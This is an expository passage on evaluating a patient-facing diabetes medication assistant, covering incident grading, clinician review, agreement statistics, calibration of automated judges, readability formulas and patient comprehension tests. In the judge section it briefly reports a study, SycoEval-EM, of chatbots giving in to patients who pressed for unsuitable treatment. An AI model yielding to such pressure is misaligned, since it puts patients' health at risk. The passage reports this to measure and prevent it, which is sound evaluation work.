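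Suppose that at 18:10 a volunteer on metformin asks what to eat after two days of diarrhoea. The supervisor presses "same day". The assistant suggests rice and bananas but doesn't tell the volunteer to seek care that day. At 18:11, the supervisor stops the conversation and phones the volunteer, who is drinking normally but has kept taking metformin. The supervisor arranges a call from the duty doctor that evening and grades the incident 3, because a volunteer who followed the answer could have become badly dehydrated. By 18:30, the off-switch holder has stopped the assistant from answering any questions about side effects, and the GP learns of the incident before eight. A programmer then searches the logs for similar answers to other volunteers and finds one from the previous week that the supervisor on duty had let through, so somebody has to phone that volunteer too. Because this is a second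 grade 3 incident in the same group, the whole trial pauses that night.

Someone reading the conversations the next day may be the first to spot a dangerous answer. The time limits then start when the reader finds it, and calling the volunteer matters even more, because they have had a day to act on the advice. The charity must also meet any reporting deadlines set by the MHRA and the ethics committee, which may be shorter than the project's own.

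During a pause, the assistant is off for everyone, recruitment stops, and each volunteer gets a message that explains why and gives the clinic's number. Restarting requires a written review that covers the cause, why the safeguards failed, any other volunteers who received the same answer, and the results of retesting the corrected assistant on a dozen variants and the full set of offline tests. The board of three advises in writing before the GP and the charity sign the review. If the GP was the supervisor on duty, the board's diabetes physician writes the clinical part. The programmers explain what went wrong but have no vote. If the correction changes the protocol, the ethics committee must approve it first. If the team can't find the cause within four weeks, the trial ends and the GP writes to tell every volunteer.

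## Checking whether the answers are medically right

The incident procedure deals with wrong answers one at a time, as people notice them. Before the diabetes team lets more patients in, it also needs to know how often the assistant is wrong and how badly. To find out, clinicians have to read the saved conversations and grade them all the same way, so the team must first decide what to count.

### What to count

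Reviewers can score each statement, each message or the whole conversation. Suppose the assistant sends three messages containing 12 medical statements, one of which is dangerously wrong. The assistant got 92% of the statements and two of the three messages right, but the conversation as a whole fails. Statement scores help programmers see what to correct. A decision about safety should rest on conversation scores, because a patient acts on everything the assistant has told them. Scoring by conversation is also stricter. If 1% of messages contain a dangerous error and a typical conversation has four messages, about 4% of conversations contain at least one such error.

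Average accuracy can improve while dangerous errors become more common. In the radiology test by Wind and colleagues, models that used a multi-step search of reference material answered 78.1% of questions correctly, compared with 76.0% for models that used a simple search. Their rate of high-risk errors was also higher, at 10.3% compared with 9.6%. The diabetes team therefore reports dangerous errors separately from accuracy.

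The assistant can fail in four ways: it can say something false, omit something the patient needs to stay safe, recommend care that is too slow or too urgent, or answer without first asking for a fact that would change the advice. Reviewers record these failures separately because they need different fixes, and because false statements are much easier to spot than omissions.

Omissions may also be the most dangerous of the four. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated every plausible action on a nine-point scale, 4,249 actions in all. A model made a severe error if it recommended an action that all three considered severely harmful, or left out one whose absence they all considered severely harmful. Across 20 language models and four clinical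 search tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and over 80% of these errors were omissions. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

The 80% figure is probably somewhat inflated. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated scoring often counted an action as missing when the model had only implied it. They also acknowledge that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might have added. But patients can't be expected to fill such gaps, and the diabetes assistant mostly provides counselling. *IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm from omissions than from wrong advice in six models. Their average scores for harm by omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while their scores for harm by wrong advice were below 0.5 in four models and about 0.6 in the other two.

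### Grading one conversation

Suppose a man in the invented project takes metformin and dapagliflozin. He has felt sick for two days and eaten very little, so he asks the assistant whether to take his tablets with food. The assistant tells him, correctly, that metformin is easier on the stomach with food. He adds that his blood sugar was normal that morning. The assistant replies that a normal reading rules out anything serious, and suggests he mention the sickness at his next appointment.

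| Question for the reviewer | Answer | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is any medical statement false? | Yes | People on dapagliflozin can develop ketoacidosis with a normal blood sugar reading |
| Is anything missing that he needs to stay safe? | Yes | The warning signs of ketoacidosis |
| Is the advice less urgent than it should be? | Yes | He should speak to a clinician that day |
| Is the advice more urgent than it should be? | No | – |
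| Did the assistant fail to ask for a fact that could change the advice? | Yes | Vomiting, stomach pain or fast breathing would make this an emergency |

The reviewer grades each fault on the project's four-point severity scale and rates how likely the harm is if the patient acts on the answer, from very unlikely to very likely. Here, the GP gives all four faults a 4 because each could delay treatment for ketoacidosis. The GP rates the harm as unlikely because most people who feel sick for two days have a stomach bug.

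As on the hazard list, likelihood doesn't change the severity grade, and any fault graded 3 or 4 is a dangerous error. The programmers use likelihood to help decide what to repair first. An unlikely harm can still happen regularly once thousands of people use the assistant.

### What to compare the answers with

Reviewers need a reference standard, meaning an agreed source of the right answer, to judge a statement false. The team can choose from three standards, all of which have gaps.

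Written guidelines are inexpensive to use, and two reviewers can check an answer against the same sentence. However, guidelines go out of date and differ between countries, as MATRI's developers found when their automated judge marked Indian guidance as wrong. Some questions have no guideline. The clinicians who checked Google's Fitbit chatbot found none for many of its wellness answers, so they looked for statements that contradicted medical consensus. The diabetes assistant answers from approved leaflets. If reviewers compare its answers only with those leaflets, they will miss any errors in the leaflets and any correct statements that are wrong for the patient who asked.

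An expert panel can judge individual cases. In Wu and colleagues' test, the three physicians' ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate. Experts who agree can still be wrong, particularly if they trained in similar places, and most of these specialists worked in academic medical centres. The panel's voting rule also affects the result. Wu and colleagues called a harm severe only if all three raters did, which keeps one overcautious rater from distorting a comparison between models. In a trial with patients, missing a danger is worse than having an unnecessary discussion, so the diabetes team applies its incident rule here too and keeps the higher grade for the time being.

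Material written by experts can also contain errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations they described. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in another. The diabetes reviewers should therefore grade the transcript rather than the supervisor's summary.

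The third standard is the patient's later medical record, which Brodeur and colleagues used to check AMIE's suggested diagnoses. It works less well for advice about medicines, because the record won't show a wrong answer if the patient ignores it, a supervisor corrects it, or the patient follows it and comes to no harm. The record can still reveal an error that no reader suspected, for example if a patient is admitted to hospital with low blood sugar two days after a conversation that looked harmless. If the consent form allows it, the GP can check every volunteer's record some weeks after their last conversation.

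### Which conversations to read

In the first trial, clinicians read all 300 conversations, at about five minutes each. At that rate, a later stage with 2,000 conversations would take about 167 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work, so the team would have to switch to a sample. The sample would include every conversation that a volunteer, a supervisor or the software had flagged as worrying, plus a random selection of the rest.

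The team can't calculate an error rate from flagged conversations alone. Suppose the assistant has 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are flagged, and clinicians find an error that needed correcting in 20 of the 50. The team could report an error rate of 40% (20 of 50) or 2% (20 of 1,000). The first figure is far too high, because people flagged those conversations when they suspected a problem. The second is correct only if the other 950 contain no errors.

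The team therefore reads a random fifth of the 950, which is 190 conversations, and finds two with errors. Each conversation in the sample stands for five, so the estimate for the unflagged group is 10 errors. This brings the estimated total to about 30, or 3%. The estimate is rough, because two errors in a sample of that size are compatible with nearly 30 in the unflagged group. But if the team had read only flagged conversations, it would have had no estimate of the errors the flags missed.

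A computer should draw the sample, since a tired clinician will tend to pick short conversations. The readers should get flagged and unflagged transcripts mixed together, without labels, or they will search the flagged ones harder. The team can also read a larger share of conversations from a small group, such as people on dapagliflozin, as long as it gives each of those conversations less weight when calculating the overall rate.

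### When two clinicians disagree

In another invented example, two clinicians separately read the same 200 conversations and flag those with an error that needed correcting.

| | Second clinician flags | Second clinician doesn't flag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First clinician flags | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| First clinician doesn't flag | 6 | 180 | 186 |
| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

The two clinicians agree on 188 of the 200 conversations, or 94%, but in nearly all of those neither saw a problem. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Each clinician flagged 7% of the conversations. If each had flagged 7% at random, both would have flagged 0.5% of them (0.07 × 0.07) and neither would have flagged 86.5% (0.93 × 0.93), so they would have agreed on 87% by chance.

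That leaves 13 percentage points of possible agreement beyond chance, and the clinicians achieved 7 of them. Kappa is 7 divided by 13, or about 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If errors had been common, the same 94% agreement would have given a much higher kappa. For example, if both clinicians had flagged the same 94 conversations, each had flagged 6 that the other didn't, and neither had flagged the remaining 94, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.88.

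*High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes this as a paradox of kappa, which appears when one outcome is far more common than the other. Some statisticians think kappa is too low in such cases. According to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, critics object that it treats raters as if they always guessed. An alternative measure, AC1, gives about 0.93 for the table above. But AC1 can be too high. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that it stays very close to the raw percentage when all the agreement falls in one cell, so it would hide how much trouble the clinicians had agreeing on what an error is. The safest course is to publish all four counts, which show that both clinicians flagged only 8 of the 20 conversations that at least one of them flagged.

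The counts also allow a rough estimate of how many errors both clinicians missed. If all 20 flagged conversations contain errors, each clinician caught 8 of the 14 that the other found, or 57%. If they also miss errors independently, about four or five more conversations with errors are among the 180 that neither flagged. The true number is probably higher, because clinicians tend to miss the same errors.

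To settle the 12 disagreements, each clinician reads the other's reasons and can change their mind. If they still differ, a third clinician decides. The team keeps the original ratings, because agreement after they compare reasons is weak evidence of how reliable the clinicians are alone. It also records why they disagreed. If one clinician overlooked a line, there is nothing more to do. If the rubric was vague, the team rewrites it and regrades the conversations it affects. Sometimes two good clinicians disagree about the right advice, and then the assistant probably shouldn't sound certain either.

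### How Google rated its Fitbit chatbot

Google's study of Insights explorer, the chatbot that explained people's Fitbit data, describes in unusual detail how to make ratings more consistent. Winslow and colleagues grouped their criteria under five principles, abbreviated as SHARP.

| Principle | What raters judged | Form of answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Level and likelihood of harm if the user acted on the answer | Rating scales |
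| Helpfulness | How helpful and how good the answer was | Rating scales |
| Accuracy | Whether the chatbot misread the question or got a fact wrong, and whether medical consensus supported it | Mostly yes or no |
| Relevance | Whether it dealt with the whole question and used the person's own data | Three choices, or yes or no |
| Personalization | Whether it used the data correctly and in a suitable tone | Yes or no |

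Fifteen physicians and scientists, some of them Google employees, rated safety and medical accuracy. Eighteen people without specialist knowledge rated the other criteria. The team measured the raters' consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but can handle more than two raters.

Raters with detailed written guidelines reached a median alpha of 0.75, compared with 0.05 for raters without them. Yes/no questions produced a slightly higher alpha than rating scales (0.28 against 0.21), but the difference was not statistically significant, so these results only weakly support the common advice to prefer yes/no questions. Training seemed to matter more. Raters who had only the guidelines reached 0.22, those who also studied labelled examples reached 0.32, and those who practised on test cases with immediate feedback reached 0.80.

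With guidelines alone, consistency was 0.75 in one experiment and 0.22 in another, so it must depend heavily on who is rating and what they are rating. The experiments appear to have involved the general raters, so it is unclear how well clinicians agree about harm. Winslow and colleagues report that their clinical raters, despite their expertise, had to settle differences in live discussions. The diabetes team can reasonably copy the practice cases, which took an afternoon, and then measure its own reviewers' agreement instead of assuming it will match Google's.

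Google also used automated raters. Simple programs measured length and readability, while a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used written instructions and a few examples to score harm, factual accuracy, completeness and tone. Winslow and colleagues recommend automated raters for frequent checks on well-defined criteria, and human raters for subjective or high-risk ones.

Of the 13,300 real users who then tried the chatbot, 10,600 kept using it after the first time. Google collected 383 survey responses, ran diary studies with 20 people and interviewed 30. People didn't know what to ask and had to start afresh each time. They also complained that the chatbot couldn't discuss some of their Fitbit data and that it told them things the app already showed. A clinician checking facts could have passed every answer that users found useless. Users particularly liked graphs, trends over time, and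 links between data such as exercise and sleep.

The developers responded with a larger version that remembered earlier conversations, handled more kinds of data and suggested follow-up questions. They also added real users' questions to their test set. Distinct words made up 22% of all words in the original set of 385 questions, below the team's own target of 30%, and 54% in the expanded set of 415. This suggests the developers had been testing the chatbot on a narrower range of language than people used. The diabetes team should likewise add its volunteers' questions to its offline tests after each stage, once it has removed anything that could identify the volunteers.

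### What automated judges can and can't see

An automated judge can read 2,000 conversations overnight, so most projects will want to use one, but it can be too harsh or too lenient. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for patient-facing assistants, found that a panel of models scored safety almost a full point lower than clinicians did. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that, on a sample of 50 answers, all four automated judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician about whether a model had expressed enough uncertainty. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), an automated judge rated 61 of 88 conversations "strong", whereas two medically trained annotators, after settling their differences, gave that rating to 42.

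A judge's sensitivity is the share of real errors it catches, and its specificity is the share of good answers it does not flag. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, had clinicians check a judge that looked for overconfident medical answers. The judge flagged every answer the clinicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of those they considered acceptable. The study's main result also depended on the choice of judge. A new set of instructions cut unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points when measured with the first judge, but by 13.1 points when measured with a second judge from another company.

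Judges have the most trouble with omissions. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three models as judges of answers to patients' questions. Clinicians had already checked the answers for missing safety information. On a measure of how often a judge would rank a complete answer above an incomplete one, the models scored between 0.49 and 0.66, where chance is 0.50. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time, so a programmer who followed the judge's advice would often have added the wrong warning.

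Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in judges that check medical notes. Shown a good note and a flawed copy, the judges scored the flawed one lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Changing the judge's instructions or letting several judges vote didn't help much. Detection improved when the judge first listed every fact in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note, but the better of two such methods still caught only 37% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged about 6% of the good ones.

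Judges do much better when people give them a definite list to check against. Ellis and colleagues asked a judge whether a voice assistant had delivered specific pieces of safety advice, and its agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.93. In the NOHARM study, the automated scorer matched each model's advice to the specialists' list of actions. Its kappa with physicians was 0.80, compared with 0.78 between the physicians themselves. The diabetes team already shows supervisors a checklist for each medicine, and a judge can use the same checklist. It can probably determine whether an answer told a person on dapagliflozin to seek emergency care for vomiting, but not whether anything is missing from the answer.

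The diabetes judge should see the whole conversation, the volunteer's medicines and the approved leaflet, but not the assistant's explanation of why it answered as it did. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 errors in logs of AI systems working with de-identified patient records. Judges given only the final answer couldn't detect errors that left it unchanged, and they wrongly flagged more than half of the correct cases. With the full record, false alarms fell to between 6% and 8%. Adding the AI system's own reasoning didn't help overall and made wrongly reported values harder to catch.

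A medically trained model is not necessarily a better judge. In Ghafouri's experiment, a model with extra medical training did worse than the general model of the same size, and was the only one of six to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. DeLucia and colleagues also found no advantage in a medically trained model. Using a panel of judges may not help either. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) had three models vote on how chatbots had responded to patients who pressed them for unsuitable treatment. The panel agreed almost perfectly with two physicians on whether a chatbot had given in. But the panel never classified a response as dodging the request, whereas the physicians did so in 5% and 11% of conversations. One of the three models had identified some of these cases, but the other two outvoted it.

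### Calibrating the judge and correcting its count

Calibrating a judge means measuring its sensitivity and specificity against clinicians' grades. The clinicians grade a set of conversations and settle their disagreements before they see the judge's verdicts. The programmers can use half of the set to improve the judge's instructions, but must keep the other half for measuring it. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends calibrating the judge separately for each criterion, because a judge that recognises false statements may still be bad at assessing urgency.

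It is difficult to find enough real errors to measure a judge's sensitivity. If 2.5% of conversations contain an error, a random sample of 400 will include about ten. A judge that catches eight of them has a measured sensitivity of 80%, but the true figure could be from 44% to 97%. If the judge catches 32 of 40 known errors, the range narrows to between 64% and 91%. The team can collect more errors by planting them in copies of good conversations, as Ghafouri did, or by choosing conversations on difficult topics. It should not choose conversations from the judge's own flags, because a set chosen that way can't give a fair estimate of what the judge missed. For this reason, Afrasyab selected an extra set of 72 answers without looking at any judge's verdict.

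Suppose the diabetes team's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and flags 80 of 2,000 conversations. The flags include 80% of the conversations with errors and 2% of those without. If *E* is the number with errors:

0.80 × *E* + 0.02 × (2,000 − *E*) = 80

This gives 0.78 × *E* = 40, so *E* is about 51.

| | Judge flags | Judge doesn't flag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains an error | 41 | 10 | 51 |
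| Contains no error | 39 | 1,910 | 1,949 |
| Total | 80 | 1,920 | 2,000 |

The judge's raw count of 80 is too high, yet it has also missed 10 errors. Nearly half of its flags are false alarms, even with a specificity of 98%, because good conversations outnumber bad ones by almost 40 to one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it as a general formula:

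error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is 0.02 ÷ 0.78, or about 2.6%.

The estimate depends on both sensitivity and specificity, and when errors are rare, a small mistake about specificity can change it greatly. If specificity were 96% instead of 98%, false alarms would account for all 80 flags, and the estimate would fall to zero. If it were 99%, the estimate would rise to about 76. The team can avoid most of this uncertainty by having clinicians read all 80 flagged conversations, which takes less than seven hours. They would find about 41 real errors, and dividing 41 by the sensitivity of 80% gives 51 again without using the specificity.

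Sensitivity is harder to check, because nobody has read the conversations that the judge passed. Suppose the programmers measured it on planted errors that were easier to catch than real ones, such as a tenfold overdose, and the judge catches only 50% of the errors that occur in practice. Then about 83 conversations would contain errors, and the judge would have missed about 42 of them instead of 10. In both cases, the 80 flagged conversations would include about 40 real errors and 40 false alarms, so only a random sample of the other 1,920 could reveal the problem. Clinicians who read 200 of those would expect to find about one error if the sensitivity is 80%, and about four if it is 50%.

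*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such mismatches cause larger errors when the judge is weaker, because the formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This number is 0.78 for the diabetes judge and was 0.55 for Afrasyab's. It is close to zero for a judge that can barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones, and no correction can then make the result reliable.

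A judge's calibration can also become outdated. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that a judge's errors may change when the assistant starts to write differently, even if patients ask the same questions. A judge calibrated on short, blunt answers might miss errors in the longer, more polished answers of a new version. The diabetes team therefore recalibrates the judge for every new version of the assistant. The team uses the judge to decide which conversations clinicians read first, but never to exclude a conversation from the random sample.

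## Checking whether patients understand the answers

A medically correct answer can still harm a patient who misreads it. Clinicians can't detect misreadings by grading transcripts, because they already know what each answer means. The diabetes team therefore has to test what its volunteers understand from the answers and what they do next.

### Four different measurements

Suppose a volunteer who takes gliclazide with breakfast and dinner asks what to do about a forgotten breakfast tablet. The assistant correctly advises skipping it, taking the next tablet at the usual time, and never taking a double dose. The team can measure four things about this exchange, and the results may conflict.

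| What the team measures | How | Result in this invented case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How hard the text is | A readability formula | Easy, about fifth grade |
| How clear the volunteer finds it | A rating from 1 to 5 | 5 |
| What the volunteer can restate | An explanation in their own words | "I leave it and wait until dinner" |
| What the volunteer then does | A question about a concrete situation, or a later phone call | Takes two tablets at dinner to catch up |

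The readability score, the rating and the explanation all look good, but the volunteer would take a double dose, which could push their blood sugar too low. A program can calculate the readability score for free, but finding out what people do takes staff time, so a project with little money may be tempted to report only the score.

### What a readability formula counts

The widely used Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

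grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

In the next example, a programmer rewrites a 120-word answer with shorter sentences and shorter words.

| | First draft | Rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words | 120 | 120 |
| Sentences | 6 | 12 |
| Syllables | 204 | 168 |
| Words per sentence | 20 | 10 |
| Syllables per word | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Reading grade | 7.80 + 20.06 − 15.59 = 12.3 | 3.90 + 16.52 − 15.59 = 4.8 |

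The answer's reading level has dropped from the last year of high school to below fifth grade. But the score doesn't measure whether the advice is right. Changing "take one tablet" to "take two tablets", or "never take a double dose" to "always take a double dose", leaves the numbers of words, sentences and syllables the same, so the answer still scores 4.8.

Medicine names also distort the score. "Dapagliflozin" has five syllables, so each time it replaces a one-syllable word in a 120-word answer, the grade rises by about 0.4. Five mentions add about two grades, even though people who take the medicine see its name on the box every day. The programmer could lower the score by writing "it", but a volunteer on three medicines might not know which one the answer is about.

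### Current chatbots and the sixth-grade target

The American Medical Association recommends writing for patients at about a sixth-grade level. Consumer chatbots usually miss this target unless the user asks for simpler language. Ying, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, entered 11 common searches about a wrist cartilage injury into four chatbots in August 2026. All 44 answers scored above sixth grade on all five readability formulas. The median Flesch-Kincaid grade was 8.1 for ChatGPT 5.5, 9.1 for Perplexity, 11.1 for Microsoft Copilot and 11.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

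The choice of formula matters too. Copilot's median was 11.1 on Flesch-Kincaid but 15.9 on the Coleman-Liau index, which counts letters instead of syllables. Even a single formula can give different results in different software. Qin, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, put 108 questions about heart failure to four chatbots in August 2025 and ran the 432 answers through two online calculators. Both calculators used SMOG, a formula that estimates the reading grade from the number of long words. These are the average grades for the 41 questions about managing the condition:

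| Chatbot | First calculator | Second calculator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek | 8.7 | 11.6 |
| Perplexity | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Copilot | 9.5 | 14.2 |

Perplexity's answers scored as the hardest to read on one of the two readability calculators and the easiest on the other. ChatGPT's answers to the 50 basic-knowledge questions averaged 8.2 on one and 15.3 on the other. Qin and colleagues point to differences in how the calculators split sentences, count syllables and round. Bulleted lists may widen the gap, since a calculator that doesn't end a sentence at each bullet will count a whole list as one sentence.

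A team should therefore use the same formula and calculator throughout the trial. It can then use the scores to check whether a new version of the assistant gives answers that are harder to read than the last version's. The scores are poor evidence that the answers meet the sixth-grade target, because another calculator might give a score several grades higher or lower.

### What patients say about clarity

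Patients may find a text clear even when readability formulas rate it as difficult. In *Readability of Chatbot Responses in Prostate Cancer and Urological Care*, Maywald, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied 231 patients at a German urology clinic. Just before their appointments, the patients asked a GPT-4 voice chatbot their own questions. They heard its answers and could read them on a tablet, then filled in a survey. The researchers scored the transcripts with three readability formulas suited to German. The answers averaged 43 on the German version of the Flesch reading-ease scale, where patient materials should score at least 70.

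The patients were much more positive. About 90% agreed that they had understood the technical language, 88% that they had understood the content, and 83% that the chatbot had put things clearly. Fewer, 71%, agreed that it had explained the information well. The abstract's range of 83–90% leaves out this lowest result. The researchers found no notable correlation between the formulas' scores and the patients' ratings, and the ratings didn't vary significantly with age or education.

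The patients may have understood the answers. Hearing and reading an answer at the same time may help, as may being able to choose the next question. But people also overestimate what they know, like to appear competent, and tend to agree with positive statements in surveys. Maywald and colleagues discuss all of these explanations but can't choose between them because they didn't test what patients had learned. The missing correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the chatbot's answers were all about equally hard and most ratings were high, which left little variation to correlate.

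Clarity ratings may not distinguish good answers from worse ones either. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from three chatbots. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness, whereas the laypeople rated all three favourably. The lay sample was very small and untypical, with an average age of about 25, but the result is a reason not to treat high ratings, including those from Mo's patients, as proof of understanding. Low ratings are more useful, since a volunteer who calls an answer confusing has probably found a real problem.

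### What people did with a chatbot's advice

The most informative study of what people do with such answers is a randomised one from Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific and balanced the groups to resemble the national population. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if they were happening to the reader. Participants then chose a healthcare service on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

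Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants in three groups had to consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). Those in the fourth could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
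| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% in every group | Under 44.2% in every group |
| People using their usual sources | Significantly more often than people using the models | No significant difference from people using the models |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher for people using their usual sources than for people using a model. In all four groups, people tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors recommended. Even the models alone chose the wrong service in more than four cases out of ten, so better communication would not have prevented every error.

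Communication failed in both directions. People left out facts the model needed. Of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues examined, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models' replies included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, compared with 95% when the models were given the full scenario.

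People often failed to pick the right condition from the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. People's final answers contained 1.33 conditions on average, of which 39% were relevant, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. People named a relevant condition 34% of the time, about half as often as the chatbots mentioned one. Lin's article mistakenly gave this 34% as the chatbots' success rate.

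Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain, but the model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

Tests without people did not predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. Simulated patients chose the right service 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time. Their scores on individual scenarios only weakly predicted which service real people would choose and were unrelated to which conditions real people would name. The diabetes team's overnight simulations can therefore find faults in the assistant,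 but can't estimate how many volunteers will misunderstand it.

The study is a limited guide to the diabetes project. Its participants were not ill or frightened, and many patients can get the right care without naming a condition. The diabetes assistant doesn't diagnose, so the results on choosing a service are more relevant to it than the results on naming conditions.

Bean and colleagues also tested old models. They collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models have far more medical knowledge. They expected newer models to do better on medical tests but were unsure whether people using them would also do better. A model that asks good follow-up questions could recover many of the facts people leave out, but it would still have to present its advice so that people pick out the right part.

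A trial in China comes closest to a repeat with newer models. The researchers planned to enrol 6,360 adults and finished the trial in July 2025, according to Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations. Each participant judged one of 48 scenarios unaided, then judged it again after consulting either DeepSeek (v3 or r1) or a search engine. The researchers can therefore measure how much each tool changed people's decisions. The entry, last updated in November 2025, includes no results.

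Studies of newer models without human users can't show whether patients understand the answers. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that GPT-5.5 did best of three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, but that all three rated some cases as less urgent than they were and made major safety errors. In that study and in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers rather than patients put the questions to the models.

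In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026) draws on the Oxford results to ask whether the NHS should help people use chatbots more safely. The diabetes team could coach its volunteers to mention all their symptoms and medicines, but the trial would then overestimate how well later users would do unless they all received the same coaching.

### Feeling informed and knowing more

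Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs in Patients*, measured what patients felt they needed to know and what they knew. They randomly assigned 45 people on dialysis for chronic kidney disease at three South Korean hospitals to a personalised chatbot, a general chatbot or usual care for four weeks. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o and drew on the same guidelines. When a patient asked about eating bananas, the general chatbot replied that people with kidney disease should limit them because they are high in potassium. The personalised chatbot asked for the patient's latest potassium result if it didn't have one, then based its advice on that result.

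The main outcome was how much more information patients felt they needed, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (urgent). Among the 42 people who finished, the average for information about medicines was 2.93 with the personalised chatbot, 3.86 with the general one and 3.71 with usual care. The personalised chatbot did significantly better than the general one on medicines and diet, but neither chatbot differed significantly from usual care. The three groups' scores on a 28-question test of kidney knowledge did not differ significantly.

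With 14 people per group and only four weeks, the trial could easily have missed a modest gain in knowledge. Its main outcome is also an ambiguous measure of comprehension, because a patient may want less information after a clear answer or a falsely reassuring one. The patients with the general chatbot wanted more information at the end than at the start, perhaps because the answers didn't meet their needs, as Hwang and colleagues suggest, or because the patients had discovered how much they didn't know.

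In interviews, some users of the general chatbot wrongly thought it had personalised its answers. A similar mistake could be dangerous in the diabetes trial, because a volunteer who assumes the assistant has read their clinic record may not mention a kidney problem. The team should also ask volunteers what they think the assistant knows about them.

### A procedure for the diabetes trial

A program calculates the Flesch-Kincaid readability grade of each message and marks any that scores above 8. The program doesn't block marked messages, because a patient needs an urgent warning even if it is badly written. A programmer checks the marked messages each week for long sentences and unexplained terms. The team judges very short messages by reading them, since one long word can change their score by several grades.

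The supervisor checks a sample of conversations using teach-back, in which the patient explains the advice in their own words. A computer picks one of each volunteer's five conversations at random, which gives 60 checks. The supervisor asks the teach-back question during the ten minutes already set aside after the conversation, with the assistant's answer hidden. The wording should make clear that the assistant is being tested: "We want to know whether it explained this well. How would you explain it to a friend who takes the same tablets?" Asking "Did you understand?" is much less useful, because most people will say yes.

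The supervisor asks what the volunteer would do in a specific situation. The assistant's answer reappears on the screen for this question, because a patient at home could reread it. The supervisor might say, "It's dinner time, and this morning's gliclazide is still in the box. How many tablets do you take now?" For dapagliflozin, the question might be, "You wake at two in the morning and vomit. Your blood sugar is normal. What do you do?" The reply shows what the volunteer intends to do. If the assistant's answer called for a definite step, such as ringing the pharmacist, a nurse phones three days later to find out what the volunteer did.

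The pharmacist prepares a list of essential points for each of the 18 combinations of medicine and question. Someone who did not watch the conversation compares the volunteer's replies with the list, and the volunteer passes only if both replies are right. The supervisor asks both questions before correcting anything, unless the assistant has made a dangerous error, which the supervisor corrects first. The supervisor corrects any misunderstanding they notice before the volunteer leaves. Each volunteer has only one check because explaining an answer aloud can improve understanding and so affect later results.

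Suppose 48 of the 60 volunteers (80%) pass. The team then splits the results by literacy, age and language, using the groups it reserved places for during recruitment.

| Group | Passed | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
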